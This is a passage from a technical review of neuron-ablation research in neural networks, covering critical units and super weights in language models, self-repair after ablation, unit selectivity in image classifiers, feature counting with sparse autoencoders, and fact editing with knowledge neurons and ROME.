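The units in such an ablation matter for everything, so someone who tested only Python and romance might wrongly conclude that they serve those two topics in particular. Some details suggest that their role isn't to carry the content of particular features. In one model, the search found the same three units whether the input was news, biography or an encyclopedia entry, in any of five languages. Perplexity above a million is also worse than guessing, since choosing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000.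 The damaged model must therefore be confidently wrong, which points to spoofing more than to missing information.

In Llama-3.3-70B, whose normal perplexity was 5.5, halving the activations of the seven critical units raised perplexity only to 6.1, while zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their sign raised it only to 26, which is odd because a reversed value should do more harm than zero if later layers read features from these units with dot products. The result makes more sense if the network depends on large values in those units and the sign matters less. Qin and colleagues suggest a possible link to attention sinks, the tokens (often the first in a text) that get most of the attention from many attention heads, but they didn't test it.

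The controls show that the effect is confined to particular units. In the 70-billion-parameter models, zeroing up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity only gradually, and zeroing units chosen by the size of their activations or gradients didn't cause a collapse either. The results were the same at three levels of numerical precision.

Most of the critical units are in the down-projection and appear to be coordinates of the MLP block's output, not neurons in the strict sense. Another control is closer to ordinary neuron ablation, because in a gated layer like Llama's, zeroing either of a neuron's two inputs sets the neuron itself to zero. When Qin and colleagues zeroed the ten highest-ranked units of this type, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Neither model came close to collapse, but the fourfold increase in the 1B model is still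 a large loss of performance on general text from removing ten neurons.

Yu, Wang and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single parameter can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" are in the down-projection, where each weight multiplies the activation of one neuron. Zeroing the neuron that a super weight multiplies therefore removes the super weight's contribution, so a single neuron can be critical by itself in a model that has a super weight.

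It is less clear how common such models are. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but found that removing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B. The largest weights in the Qwen model were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight. Qwen2.5-1.5B may still have critical units, since Qin and colleagues found a set of 11 in its instruction-tuned version.

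### Later layers can hide the damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. They measured the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's chosen token, and how far that score fell after they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

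In one language model, ablating an attention layer that contributed strongly often led a later attention layer to increase its own contribution. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a model at random during training, so dropout doesn't explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the expected and the actual change in the correct token's score. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the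 head.

Part of the repair happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the stream shrinks depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing shrank the stream every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resampling 90.66% of the time.

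Another part comes from later neurons that oppose the ablated component. Suppose a component adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, reacting to it, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. In LLaMA-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's effect. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

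These experiments removed heads or whole layers. Ahmad and colleagues did a similar experiment with MLP neurons, in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in score between the right and the wrong answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each of 81 later units. For 68 of them, the contribution changed with the dose roughly along a straight line,

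$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda ,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. For 52 of the 68 the slope $\gamma_r$ was negative, meaning that the unit already opposed the main neurons in the intact model and opposed them less as their signal weakened. On this account nothing switches on after an ablation. Existing opposition simply fades.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. Their evidence is good for the task they studied, since lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between. But they used only one task and chose units whose outputs make words about truth and falsity more or less likely, so the share of units that act as opponents may differ elsewhere. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to the rescaling of the residual stream. This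 doesn't contradict the estimate of around 30%, because they swapped one or two neurons' activations for those from the opposite statement, which might not shrink the stream the way removing a whole head does.

Compensation can distort measurements of specificity in either direction. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the right answer's score on both Python and romance, and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 0.7 on romance only. Zeroing the neuron then lowers the Python score by 1 and the romance score by 0.3, so the ablation looks more than three times as harmful to Python, although the neuron contributes equally to both. If the later unit responds on Python instead, the ablation looks more harmful to romance than to Python, its target. Behavioural scores measure only the damage that remains after compensation, but researchers can avoid this distortion by reading the features immediately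 after the ablated layer or by holding later layers at their normal activations.

Qin and colleagues suggest that compensation may also explain why zeroing one critical unit does little damage, because the other critical units make up for the loss until none is left and the model suddenly fails. Superposition would also produce sudden failures, once small losses push a feature below a threshold. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

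### Any large removal costs something

Removing enough of a network's units harms it, no matter which ones are chosen. When Pochinkov and colleagues set a random half of the attention units in an image classifier to their peak values, accuracy fell from 80% to 48%, and when they replaced 90% of the units, it fell to 0.2%. Matched controls are therefore most important in studies that prune hundreds or thousands of neurons to remove a capability.

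A control that zeroes random neurons needs more than one random draw. Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random neurons in Llama-3.2-1B in each of 100 draws, and perplexity averaged 113 with a standard deviation of 191. Since perplexity can't fall below 1, a few draws must have done far more damage than the rest. Zeroing ten random neurons changed almost nothing. Random neurons may also be inactive on the test texts, and zeroing an inactive neuron has no effect. Zeroing neuron $i$ removes $h_i v_i$ from the block's output, so a fair control should match the typical size of that vector as well as the layer and the number of neurons.

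Even a good control can't separate the damage due to shared neurons from the general effects of removing neurons. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, zeroing the target's 50 neurons weakens another feature by 5% on average, and by the $d/n$ rule so does zeroing any 50 neurons. The control would do as much collateral damage as the real ablation, so subtracting it would leave nothing, even though all of the damage comes from shared neurons. The control does show whether the chosen neurons matter more to the target than others do, but explaining the harm to everything else takes more specific tests.

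### Four tests for shared features

The following tests are an original proposal based on the calculations in the previous section. Each gives a result we should expect if an ablation harms romance because romance shares neurons with Python.

1. The damage falls on inputs where the neuron was active for the other feature. Zeroing the Python-and-romance neuron should harm romance passages and spare weather reports, whereas removing critical units harms all text. Since zeroing an inactive neuron never does anything, the more telling comparison is between passages on which the neuron is equally active, with and without romance. Zeroing removes the same vector from both. If the harm is just as great without romance, the loss of the romance feature can't be the explanation.

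2. The damage persists under mean ablation, with the mean taken over general text. On romance, the neuron's activation falls from 3 to 0.35 instead of to 0, which removes 88% of its contribution. About 88% of the drop in the romance read-out should therefore remain. If most of it disappears, the cause was probably the unusual value of zero.

3. The damage grows with the feature's weight on the neuron. Because the loss goes with the squared weight, a feature with three times the weight should lose nine times as much. Disruption of all processing would show no such pattern. The experimenter needs an estimate of each feature direction and should measure the loss right after the ablated layer, before later layers can compensate.

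4. The damage disappears when the experimenter restores the feature's component. If $w_j$ is the romance direction, with length 1, zeroing neuron $i$ lowers the romance read-out by $W_{ij} h_i$. Adding $W_{ij} h_i\, w_j$ to the remaining activations brings it back to its old value. Adding a vector of the same length in a random direction should not help.

The restoration test repairs the feature's own read-out but can leave false signals in others. In the earlier example of two features at right angles, zeroing the second neuron on a romance text leaves both read-outs at 0.5. Restoring the romance component returns the romance read-out to 1 but doesn't remove the false Python signal. The restoration also puts a fraction $W_{ij}^2$ of the neuron's old activation back on the neuron. If the feature lies almost entirely on that neuron, restoring it nearly undoes the ablation, so the recovery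 proves little.

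## Ablations compared by how many features a neuron carries

If ablating a neuron does damage because features share it, the damage should spread more widely when more features share it. Testing this requires measuring the total damage separately from its spread, which is the number of features or tasks among which the total is divided. In the linear model used so far, zeroing a neuron that carries all of one feature removes as much signal as zeroing a neuron that carries 2% of each of 50 features, but the second loss is spread across 50 features instead of one.

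If $d_k$ is the loss on feature or class $k$, and no loss is negative, then

$$\text{size} = \sum_k d_k , \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2} .$$

This measure of spread, the participation ratio, is 1 for the dedicated neuron and 50 for the shared one. Few experiments report anything like it. Most report the total damage, or the damage to whatever was damaged most.

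### Selective units in image classifiers

The question is older than work on language models. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). In the convolutional networks, they treated each feature map (the activations of one filter at every position in the image) as one unit.

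They scored how strongly each unit prefers one class with the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} ,$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. Morcos and colleagues then zeroed one unit at a time and measured the rise in loss over the whole test set. (They chose zero because mean ablation did more harm in the CIFAR-10 network, the reverse of the result in GPT-2 small. Zero is a common value after a ReLU, which may be why.)

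Selective units were no more important than the rest. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps also mattered no more than unselective ones. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which is also high for units that are informative about several classes. They concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

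These results concern only the size of the damage, because the loss over a whole test set can't show whether the damage fell on one class or on hundreds. Depth also complicates the result about size. Ablations in early layers did more harm than ablations in late ones, and units become more selective with depth, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, nearly all of the negative relationship in the CIFAR-10 network came from early layers, and late layers showed none.

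The index also doesn't reliably show how many features a unit carries. If a unit is equally active on $m$ of $K$ classes and silent on the others, its selectivity is $(K-m)/(K+m-2)$. With 1,000 classes, a unit active on 20 unrelated classes still scores 0.96, close to the score of 1 for a unit active on a single class. A unit that detects fur and is active on 200 kinds of animal scores 0.67, although it carries only one feature.

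Another experiment by Morcos and colleagues comes closer to varying how much a network has to store. They shuffled some of the training labels, so that networks of the same design had to memorise individual images instead of learning general patterns. They then zeroed more and more units in random order. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the memorising networks, though networks with more wrong labels did not always lose accuracy faster. They argue that memorising uses more of the network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to remove something the network needs. This fits the idea that networks storing more are more fragile, but the experiment again measured the size of the damage, and they did not count the features.

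### Small average losses, large losses for a few classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit ablations and measured the effect on each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

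Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. An average drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes means a net total of 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110, but these two classes would still account for at least a third of it. The damage from ablating this unit was therefore small on average and highly concentrated.

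More than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when ablated, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some loss by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which they randomly rotated a layer's axes and zeroed one rotated coordinate instead of a unit. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when a real unit was ablated. Real units are therefore more specialised than arbitrary directions, as expected if the features are at least partly aligned with them.

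Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result on selectivity, that removing a less selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy more. They showed that this result was incomplete, because removing a more selective unit tended to do more harm to the class that suffered most. The damage from removing less selective units was therefore probably spread over more classes. This is the best evidence from image networks that damage spreads further when a unit serves more purposes.

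However, the number of classes an ablation harms depends on how general a feature is as well as on how many features share the unit. Removing the bed unit harmed both the youth hostel and bedroom classes because pictures of both contain beds, so a single feature is enough to explain the damage. Another unit responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it harmed the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes. Someone who saw only that list of classes might mistake the unit for a polysemantic neuron.

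Some classes did slightly better after an ablation, though they had no obvious connection to what the unit detected. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same effect in another image classifier, VGG-19, after removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer. Superposition could produce these gains, since removing a neuron also removes the false signals it sent to other features. Competition between classes could also produce them, because a network that stops recognising bedrooms also stops mistaking other rooms for bedrooms.

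Removing several units chosen for one class had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered a given class's accuracy most. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units changed almost nothing. They didn't report how the removals affected other classes, so the results show that a class depends on a small group of units but not how specific the group is to that class.

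Training methods that discourage reliance on single units changed how much harm ablation did. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet while randomly switching off half of the last convolutional layer's units in each batch. Removing any one unit from that layer afterwards did much less harm to the worst-hit class, and the information about each class was scattered over many units. Fewer units in the layer responded to a recognisable visual concept, overall accuracy was 2% lower, and ablations one layer earlier did more harm than they did without this training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also reduced the worst class losses in all layers.

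Scattering also makes single ablations harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy between units may explain why studies of selectivity disagree, since removing one unit does little when others carry the same information. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a consistent finding that ablating two neurons together often did more harm than the sum of the two separate ablations. A small effect from ablating a single neuron may therefore mean either that the neuron carries little information or that other neurons can compensate for its loss.

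### Neurons that seem to carry one feature

A nearly dedicated neuron is the other extreme, and the best-known candidate is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, here a vector of 4,096 numbers. One of the 4,096 tracked whether the review was positive or negative. (It is a coordinate of the memory, so it isn't a neuron in the sense used for transformers.)

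A threshold on this one unit classified film reviews from the IMDB dataset with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that the unit contained nearly everything the model retained about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 during generation, the model produced positive or negative reviews respectively, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences.

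Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim by removing the sentiment neuron. They trained separate classifiers on the network's full final memory vector, on the vector without the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Input to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
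|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points and slightly raised it on the Stanford data. Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random samples of 100 units each. On the Stanford data, classifiers using these samples usually did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone, whose accuracy was in the lower tail of the samples' results.

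This shows that sentiment is also available from other units, but it doesn't measure the damage an ablation would do. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, and that classifier could learn to read sentiment from the 4,095 remaining units. The language model's weights are fixed, so it can't adapt when a unit is zeroed, and its predictions could suffer badly even if other units still carry the information. Neither group measured how zeroing the neuron affects predictions unrelated to sentiment. The unit's specificity is therefore unknown, even though it has been a standard example of a dedicated neuron for years.

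Transformers also have neurons that seem to serve a single context. Gurnee and colleagues described one for French text, and Quirke and colleagues (2023) studied one for German. One test is to set the French neuron to zero and compare the loss on French with the loss on other languages. If the neuron is already inactive on English, an unchanged loss there would only confirm what the activations had shown. Comparing several kinds of French text would be more informative, because the neuron might also carry a second feature found only in some French text, such as legal language. Mean ablation would be a harder test on English, because it changes the neuron's value there too.

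A neuron can respond strongly to a property even if the network doesn't depend on it for tasks involving that property. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a transformer that fills in hidden patches of radar images. They identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise in such images. They then ran the model on a noisy image but gave these neurons the values they would have had on the clean image. This recovered −2.5% of the lost quality, so the result was slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other neurons, all in the first MLP layer, recovered 44.1%.

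Singh and Krishna chose the 64 neurons by estimating each one's effect on reconstruction quality, then tested them on new scenes. The neurons weren't specific to noise, since mean-ablating them on clean images also lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene, by 0.042. Mean-ablating any of six control sets, matched to the 64 neurons in layer and in how much the ablation altered the layer's output, changed the correlation by less than 0.002. As in the work of Morcos and colleagues, the experiment measures the effect on one overall score, so it doesn't show which parts of a scene suffer.

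### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared neurons in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, by the number of features each one carries. They took sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 entries per layer and had a language model describe each entry. Because several entries may describe much the same thing, such as different breeds of dog, they clustered entries with similar descriptions. They measured a neuron's polysemanticity as the number of clusters it was connected to with a strength above 0.2.

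If the connection strength is the neuron's entry in a feature direction of length 1, a strength of at least 0.2 means the neuron carries at least 4% of the feature. Entries in a random direction would seldom reach 0.2, because GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 coordinates and a typical entry would be about 0.04. Over a third of the neurons with any strong connection were connected to one or two clusters, but a few "super-neurons" were connected to more than 500.

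Gong and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 20, suppressing the neuron with factors below 1 and amplifying it with factors above 1. They measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved toward words associated with the neuron's own features. In general, the more clusters a neuron was connected to, the larger the shift. Amplifying the super-neurons had by far the largest effects, but masking them had less effect than masking neurons with fewer features.

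The earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons suggests how this could happen. Each neuron carries 2% of each of about 500 features. If one of those features is present, zeroing the neuron changes the read-outs of the others by 0.02 each, so with a threshold of 0.3, the absent features still read as absent. Multiplying the activation by 20 adds 19 times what zeroing removes, which changes each read-out by 0.38. About half of the read-outs rise, so about 250 absent features pass the threshold and appear present.

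Masking might have a larger effect when a neuron carries fewer features because each feature depends on it more. Masking a neuron that carries 20% of each of ten features removes ten times as much from each feature as masking the neuron with 500 features, but only a fifth as much in total. This explanation is a guess based on the toy network, and Gong and colleagues didn't test it.

Their measurements don't establish that damage spreads more widely from neurons with more features. They measured the size of shifts toward a neuron's own features, but didn't count how many unrelated predictions changed. They also don't describe matching neurons by their usual activation. Multiplying a large activation by 20 changes the model more than multiplying a small one, and the neurons with many connections may be the ones with large activations. The SAEs they used represent vectors the size of the residual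 stream, so their "neurons" are coordinates of those vectors, not MLP neurons, and heavy sharing among them is less surprising.

A separate experiment in the same work did measure effects on other features, but it changed feature directions instead of neurons. Gong and colleagues pushed the activations along one SAE feature's direction and checked the model's predictions for words associated with another feature whose description was unrelated. The predictions shifted toward those words, and shifted more when the two directions had a larger cosine, as overlapping directions should cause. In the layer of Pythia-70M for which they give the distribution, 85.5% of feature pairs had a cosine below 0.1, so most pairs should interfere little. The reported shifts are also the largest for each test sentence across the push strengths the researchers tried.

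### Neurons for a word and neurons for one of its senses

Ait Hou and Hwa compared MLP neurons that distinguish two senses of a word with neurons that don't. For each neuron and word, they divided the difference between its average activations on the two senses by the standard deviation. They called a neuron sense-selective if this ratio was above 2, and sense-blind if the ratio was below 0.5 and the neuron was more active than the median. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

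The reported figure for GPT-2, that sense-selective ablations are 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ones, appears to average two very different results, about 2.8 for the neurons of one sense and 10.5 for those of the other. The underlying effects were all below 3 points of perplexity, and the specificity score combines the size of the effects with their spread.

Other measurements by Ait Hou and Hwa separate the two better. They measured the size of an ablation's effect with KL divergence, which captures how much the model's predictions change overall. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating the same number of sense-blind or random neurons. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The divergences were tiny, between about 0.0001 and 0.001. They also tested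 whether GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense. Its accuracy was 73% before ablation, and fell by 8 percentage points without the sense-selective neurons and by less than 1 without the sense-blind ones.

The evidence on how damage spreads comes from ablating neurons for single words in one layer. Removing the sense-blind neurons for "match" affected both senses almost equally, with a difference of 0.010. Removing the sense-selective neurons produced a difference 5.5 times as large, and across ten words the ratio ranged from 5 to 72. These ratios compare very small numbers, but they all indicate that sense-blind neurons can't be used to affect one sense alone.

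Ablating a sense-blind neuron can damage both senses of a word evenly without the neuron carrying more features than others. A neuron that detects only the word "bank" carries one feature, and both senses depend on it, much as recognizing either a youth hostel or a bedroom depends on the bed unit.

Neurons that respond to a shared word may often be mistaken for neurons that respond to two concepts. In a dataset of ambiguous words, when two inputs activated a neuron classed as polysemantic by standard scores, the inputs shared a word form about 57% of the time. Ait Hou and Hwa also used a method that needs no information about word senses to identify neurons that respond reliably to a particular word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. The effect of word form on neuron overlap is strongest in early layers. To measure it, they divide the extra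 overlap from sharing a word instead of a meaning by the difference in overlap between the most and the least similar sentences. This ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last.

Counting with SAE features, as Gong and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem. In the SAEs that Ait Hou and Hwa examined, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word didn't distinguish its senses, and an SAE with four times as many entries did no better. One GPT-2 feature failed to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic description was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". A count that relies on such descriptions could put this feature in the wrong cluster and so be wrong for every neuron connected to it.

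## Editing the neurons attributed to single facts

Facts are convenient for measuring collateral damage. Editing a language model to name Cork as the capital of Ireland should change its answer to one question without changing its answers to thousands of others. If the edit changes only a few neurons, superposition predicts that it will also damage any other facts that use those neurons.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

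In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to find the neurons that express a fact, which they called knowledge neurons. They studied BERT-base, which fills in blanks in text and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. Their dataset contained 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of about nine differently worded prompts per relation.

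The method begins by scoring every neuron on every prompt. If $\bar h_i$ is the neuron's normal activation at the blank, and $P(a)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to $a$, the score is

$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar h_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar h_i)\, d\alpha .$$

This is a form of integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the answer is to the neuron as its activation rises from zero to normal. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since the formula varies only one neuron, the exact integral equals $P(\bar h_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the correct answer's probability drops when that neuron alone is set to zero. The score therefore shares the weaknesses of zero ablation. It also doesn't measure the neuron's effect on other facts.

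To refine the results, Dai and colleagues first kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score for each prompt. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for most of a fact's prompts, reasoning that neurons responding to the wording would differ from one prompt to the next. They initially set this threshold at 70% of the prompts, then moved it in steps of 5 percentage points until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact partly reflects this chosen range, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons.

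Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% of its original value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues zeroed the neurons with the largest activations instead, the probability fell by only 1.47%. This is a weak baseline, because those neurons are about as active on random text as on the fact. Zeroing the knowledge neurons still leaves about 70% of the original probability, so much of the fact must depend on other parts of the network, or later layers must compensate.

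### How many facts share a neuron

Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The second number is about 200 times what chance would give if the neurons were spread evenly over the network, though Dai and colleagues describe it as almost no sharing. An edit also affects all other facts, not just one.

If the 34 relations are equally large and the averages hold for all pairs, each fact has roughly 815 others in its own relation and 26,900 in other relations. Adding up its neuron overlaps with all of them gives a rough total of 3,400, or about 830 for each of its 4.13 neurons. The average neuron assigned to a fact is therefore also assigned to about 830 other facts, most of them from other relations. Some sharing is unavoidable, because 27,738 facts with 4.13 neurons each would need over three times as many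 neurons as BERT-base has if none were shared. But an even spread would give each neuron only about three facts, so the assignments must be concentrated on far fewer neurons, most of them in the top layers.

A neuron that serves 830 facts might promote the word "London", which answers questions about birthplaces, headquarters and capitals, so it isn't necessarily polysemantic. Dai and colleagues collected web texts to see when knowledge neurons are active. The average activation was 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that contained the subject without the answer. The neurons for Ireland's capital also responded to the relation. They averaged 6.36 on a text about a trip to the "capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one that called Dublin an iconic destination. An edit should therefore have little effect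 on most text, but it could still affect many other facts.

### Updating facts and erasing relations in BERT

Before updating a fact, Dai and colleagues discarded any of its neurons that 10% or more of the relation's other facts shared. This was a safeguard against collateral damage, so their results apply to neurons selected for being shared less. They then changed what each remaining neuron writes to the residual stream:

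$$v_i' = v_i - t + 8t' ,$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers. The edit adds a multiple of $8t' - t$ to the block's output wherever the neuron is active, so collateral damage should take a recognisable form, with the new answer turning up in response to other questions.

Dai and colleagues tried this edit on ten facts per relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. They report that editing the knowledge neurons did little harm to other facts. The random edits raised perplexity by 10.1 on facts with the same relation and by 4.3 on facts with other relations, so writing a large word vector into a few neurons does harm even when the neurons have no known connection to the fact.

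To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons most often attributed to its facts. The table shows perplexity before and after.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on the erased relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
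| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The damage looks small next to the intended effect because the last column averages it over many relations. Taking logarithms converts the perplexities to losses, which are easier to add. Erasing work location raised the loss by 0.88 on that relation and by 0.096 on the others. If 33 other relations contribute equally, their combined increase is about 3.2, more than three times the effect on the target. The combined increase also exceeds the intended effect for citizenship and occupation, though not for place of birth. For two of the erased relations, BERT had perplexities of 1,450 and 2,279 before the erasure, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of less than one in a thousand, so there was little knowledge to erase.

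### Knowledge neurons on a harder test

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared knowledge-neuron editing with their own method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. They measured specificity on neighbouring facts, which have the same relation and the same true answer but a different subject. For example, if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, other museums in Paris should stay in Paris. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each editor met these conditions, along with a fluency score that falls when the model repeats itself.

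| Editor | Edit succeeds | Succeeds on paraphrases | Neighbours keep the true answer | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 |

On this test, knowledge-neuron editing hardly changed the target fact, though it appears nearly as specific as ROME. It raised the success score by 6.5 points and lowered the score on neighbours by 5.2, while ROME raised success by 77.8 points and lowered the neighbour score by 2.7. Knowledge-neuron editing also reduced fluency more than any other method in the table. It may have performed worse because it was moved from BERT to a model that predicts the next word.

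### What ROME changes

ROME edits the down-projection of one MLP layer, the matrix $W$ whose columns are the vectors $v_i$. It treats the layer as a memory in which the whole vector of neuron activations is a key and the block's output is the value stored under it. The key $k_*$ for a subject is the layer's activation vector at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". The new matrix is

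$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*} ,$$

where $C$ measures how neurons' activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by another key $k$ shows what happens to other inputs. The block's output changes by

$$p\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad p = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*} .$$

The edit changes the output by the intended amount for the edited key, where $p$ is 1, and by a fraction $p$ of that amount, in the same direction, for any other key. It doesn't affect other facts if their keys have no overlap with the edited one. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to patterns that are common in ordinary text.

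Two facts can share neurons without having overlapping keys. Suppose a layer has two neurons, $C$ is the identity matrix, and an edit must change the output for fact 1 by $\delta$. The table compares ROME with an edit that changes only neuron 1's output vector.

| Fact | Activations | Change when editing neuron 1 only | Change under ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | (0.6, 0.8) | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
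| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | $1.33\,\delta$ | 0 |
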